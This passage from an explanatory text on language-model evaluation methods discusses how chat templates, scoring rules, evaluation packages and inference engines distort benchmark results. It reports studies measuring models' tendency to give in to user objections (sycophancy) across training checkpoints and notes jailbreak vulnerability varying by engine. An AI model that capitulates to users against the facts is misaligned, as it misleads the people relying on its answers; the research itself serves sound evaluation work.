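Despite the DPO result, a model can give in on different questions in the two formats. Huang and Cai correlated each checkpoint's pattern in role tags with its pattern in the chat template. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96 for 11 of 17 released models. For the other six, it ranged from 0.18 for K2-Horizon 7B to 0.54 for Olmo 3 7B Think. For base models, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.89. Using role tags to find the questions on which K2-Horizon 7B is most vulnerable would therefore reveal little about its behaviour in the chat format.

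One of the study's clearest findings about timing comes from only one format. In the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, the phase that introduced instruction data, Olmo 3 7B's capitulation score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 with role tags. Huang and Cai couldn't confirm this with the chat template because the early checkpoints failed the comprehension check in that format.

The failed cells neither support nor contradict the role-tag result. The instruction data could have made the model more likely to give in generally, or it could have taught the model to treat "User:" and "Assistant:" as a real conversation in which objections matter. When the user stated an opinion along with the question, before any answer from the assistant, the model followed it about as often before the 2,000 steps as after, which is some evidence against a general rise in agreeableness. Testing the checkpoints with another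 format that the early ones can handle, perhaps with different speaker names, could show whether the increase in giving in depends on those two labels.

### How software defaults enter the comparison

Evaluation software makes many of these choices automatically. The software for FLARE, a set of financial tasks used in two published benchmarks, sends raw prompts by default, even to instruction-tuned models, and the benchmark doesn't specify which kind of prompt to use. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) ran six open models with raw prompts and again with each model's chat template, on five tasks and with up to four output limits, for 204 cells in total.

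Their main finding concerns the rules for reading answers. FLARE's general rule checks the answer options in the order the dataset lists them and returns the first one that appears anywhere in the output. The LM Evaluation Harness, the widely used package from which FLARE's software derives, returns the option that appears earliest in the output. Two of the six models were Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version, so their scores can also be used to compare checkpoints. Both received raw prompts, and the rules in each pair of rows scored the same kind of output.

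| Task and rule for reading the answer | Base | Instruct | Apparent effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news: first option in the dataset's list | 76.4% | 35.5% | −40.9 points |
| Sentiment of financial news: first option in the output | 76.4% | 76.5% | +0.1 points |
| Credit risk: no option found counts as wrong | 1.5% | 20.5% | +19.0 points |
| Credit risk: no option found usually counts as "good" | 67.5% | 48.5% | −19.0 points |

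On the sentiment task, the instruct model often restated the question, including all of its answer options. FLARE's rule then picked "positive" because it comes first in the list, whatever the model went on to answer. On the credit task, only 2% of the base model's outputs named an option. FLARE's rule for that task counts most of the rest as "good", which is the right answer 66% of the time, so a model that rarely names an option can score higher than one that usually does.

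Even with a chat template, the score depended on the choice of rule in 13 of 18 cells. Agreement between templates can also be misleading. EuroLLM-9B-Instruct scored exactly 66.0% on the credit task with both raw and chat prompts at all four output limits. A crossed analysis would find no template effect, but always answering "good" also scores 66.0%. With raw prompts, nearly all of the model's scored answers were restatements of the question. Before interpreting an interaction of zero, the researcher should check that the scores aren't stuck at a value like this, which for a disposition could be a refusal rate of 0% or 100% in every cell.

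Turning on a chat template in the LM Evaluation Harness, where it is off by default, can change more than the markers. According to the documentation on chat templates, it also removes the space that the software normally puts between the prompt and the answer, and splits worked examples into separate user and assistant turns. A comparison with the template on and off can therefore change three things at once. The missing space matters most when the software compares token probabilities, because it can change the answer's first token. Users can switch off the separate turns to test the markers more cleanly.

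Different evaluation packages can give different scores even with the same settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three popular packages, and the scores spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages use the model's probabilities differently; for example, one compares complete answers and another compares only the letters A, B, C and D. This is another reason not to subtract one evaluation's score from another's.

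The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can alter a prompt after the template is applied. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) prepared the full prompts themselves and ran them on several engines with the same weights. One small reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on school maths problems, depending on the engine. Part of the gap came from Ollama, an engine that added a start token even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the token raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

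This kind of error can look like a template effect. Suppose a chat template already includes a start token and a plain-text prompt doesn't. An engine that always adds one gives the plain-text prompt one start token, as intended, but gives the chat prompt two. The choice of engine can also affect dispositions. The same reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) varied by 8.9 points between engines.

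Matching prompts and settings doesn't remove every difference between engines, because they also round numbers and order calculations differently. The simplest protection is to run all the cells of a crossed design on the same version of one engine, with the same settings, and to repeat the most important cells on a second engine if a small effect matters.

### What to record

The most useful record is the rendered input of each checkpoint, token by token. The name of a template isn't enough. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) prints the full input for Apertus-8B-Instruct, whose template adds a sentence about who made the model, its knowledge cutoff date, the current date, and a line that turns deliberation off. If a researcher tests one checkpoint on Monday and another on Tuesday under this template, the two inputs differ. Using the same fixed date in every run prevents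 this.

Some models have no chat template. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, instead comes with a separate program that builds its prompts, with one mode for chat and another for thinking. *DUET* (2026), a study of RL training, prints the exact text around each question, so readers can see that its Qwen3 base models received chat markers but no system message.

A few settings deserve their own entries, because they are easy to overlook in a long token list:

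- the system message, and whether the researcher or the template supplied it;
- the start token, and how many times it appears;
- the thinking setting, including any empty thinking block, together with the output limit;
- the delimiters, such as a space or line break before the answer;
- the versions of the evaluation package, the inference engine and the tokenizer files.

Published papers often omit the engine. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 conference papers and identified 9,018 that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

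The score for each question should also be kept, because averages aren't enough to calculate a paired interval. The full outputs are worth keeping for rescoring. The token list should come from the engine if it can report what it processed. A list saved from the tokenizer would have missed the start token that Ollama added afterwards.
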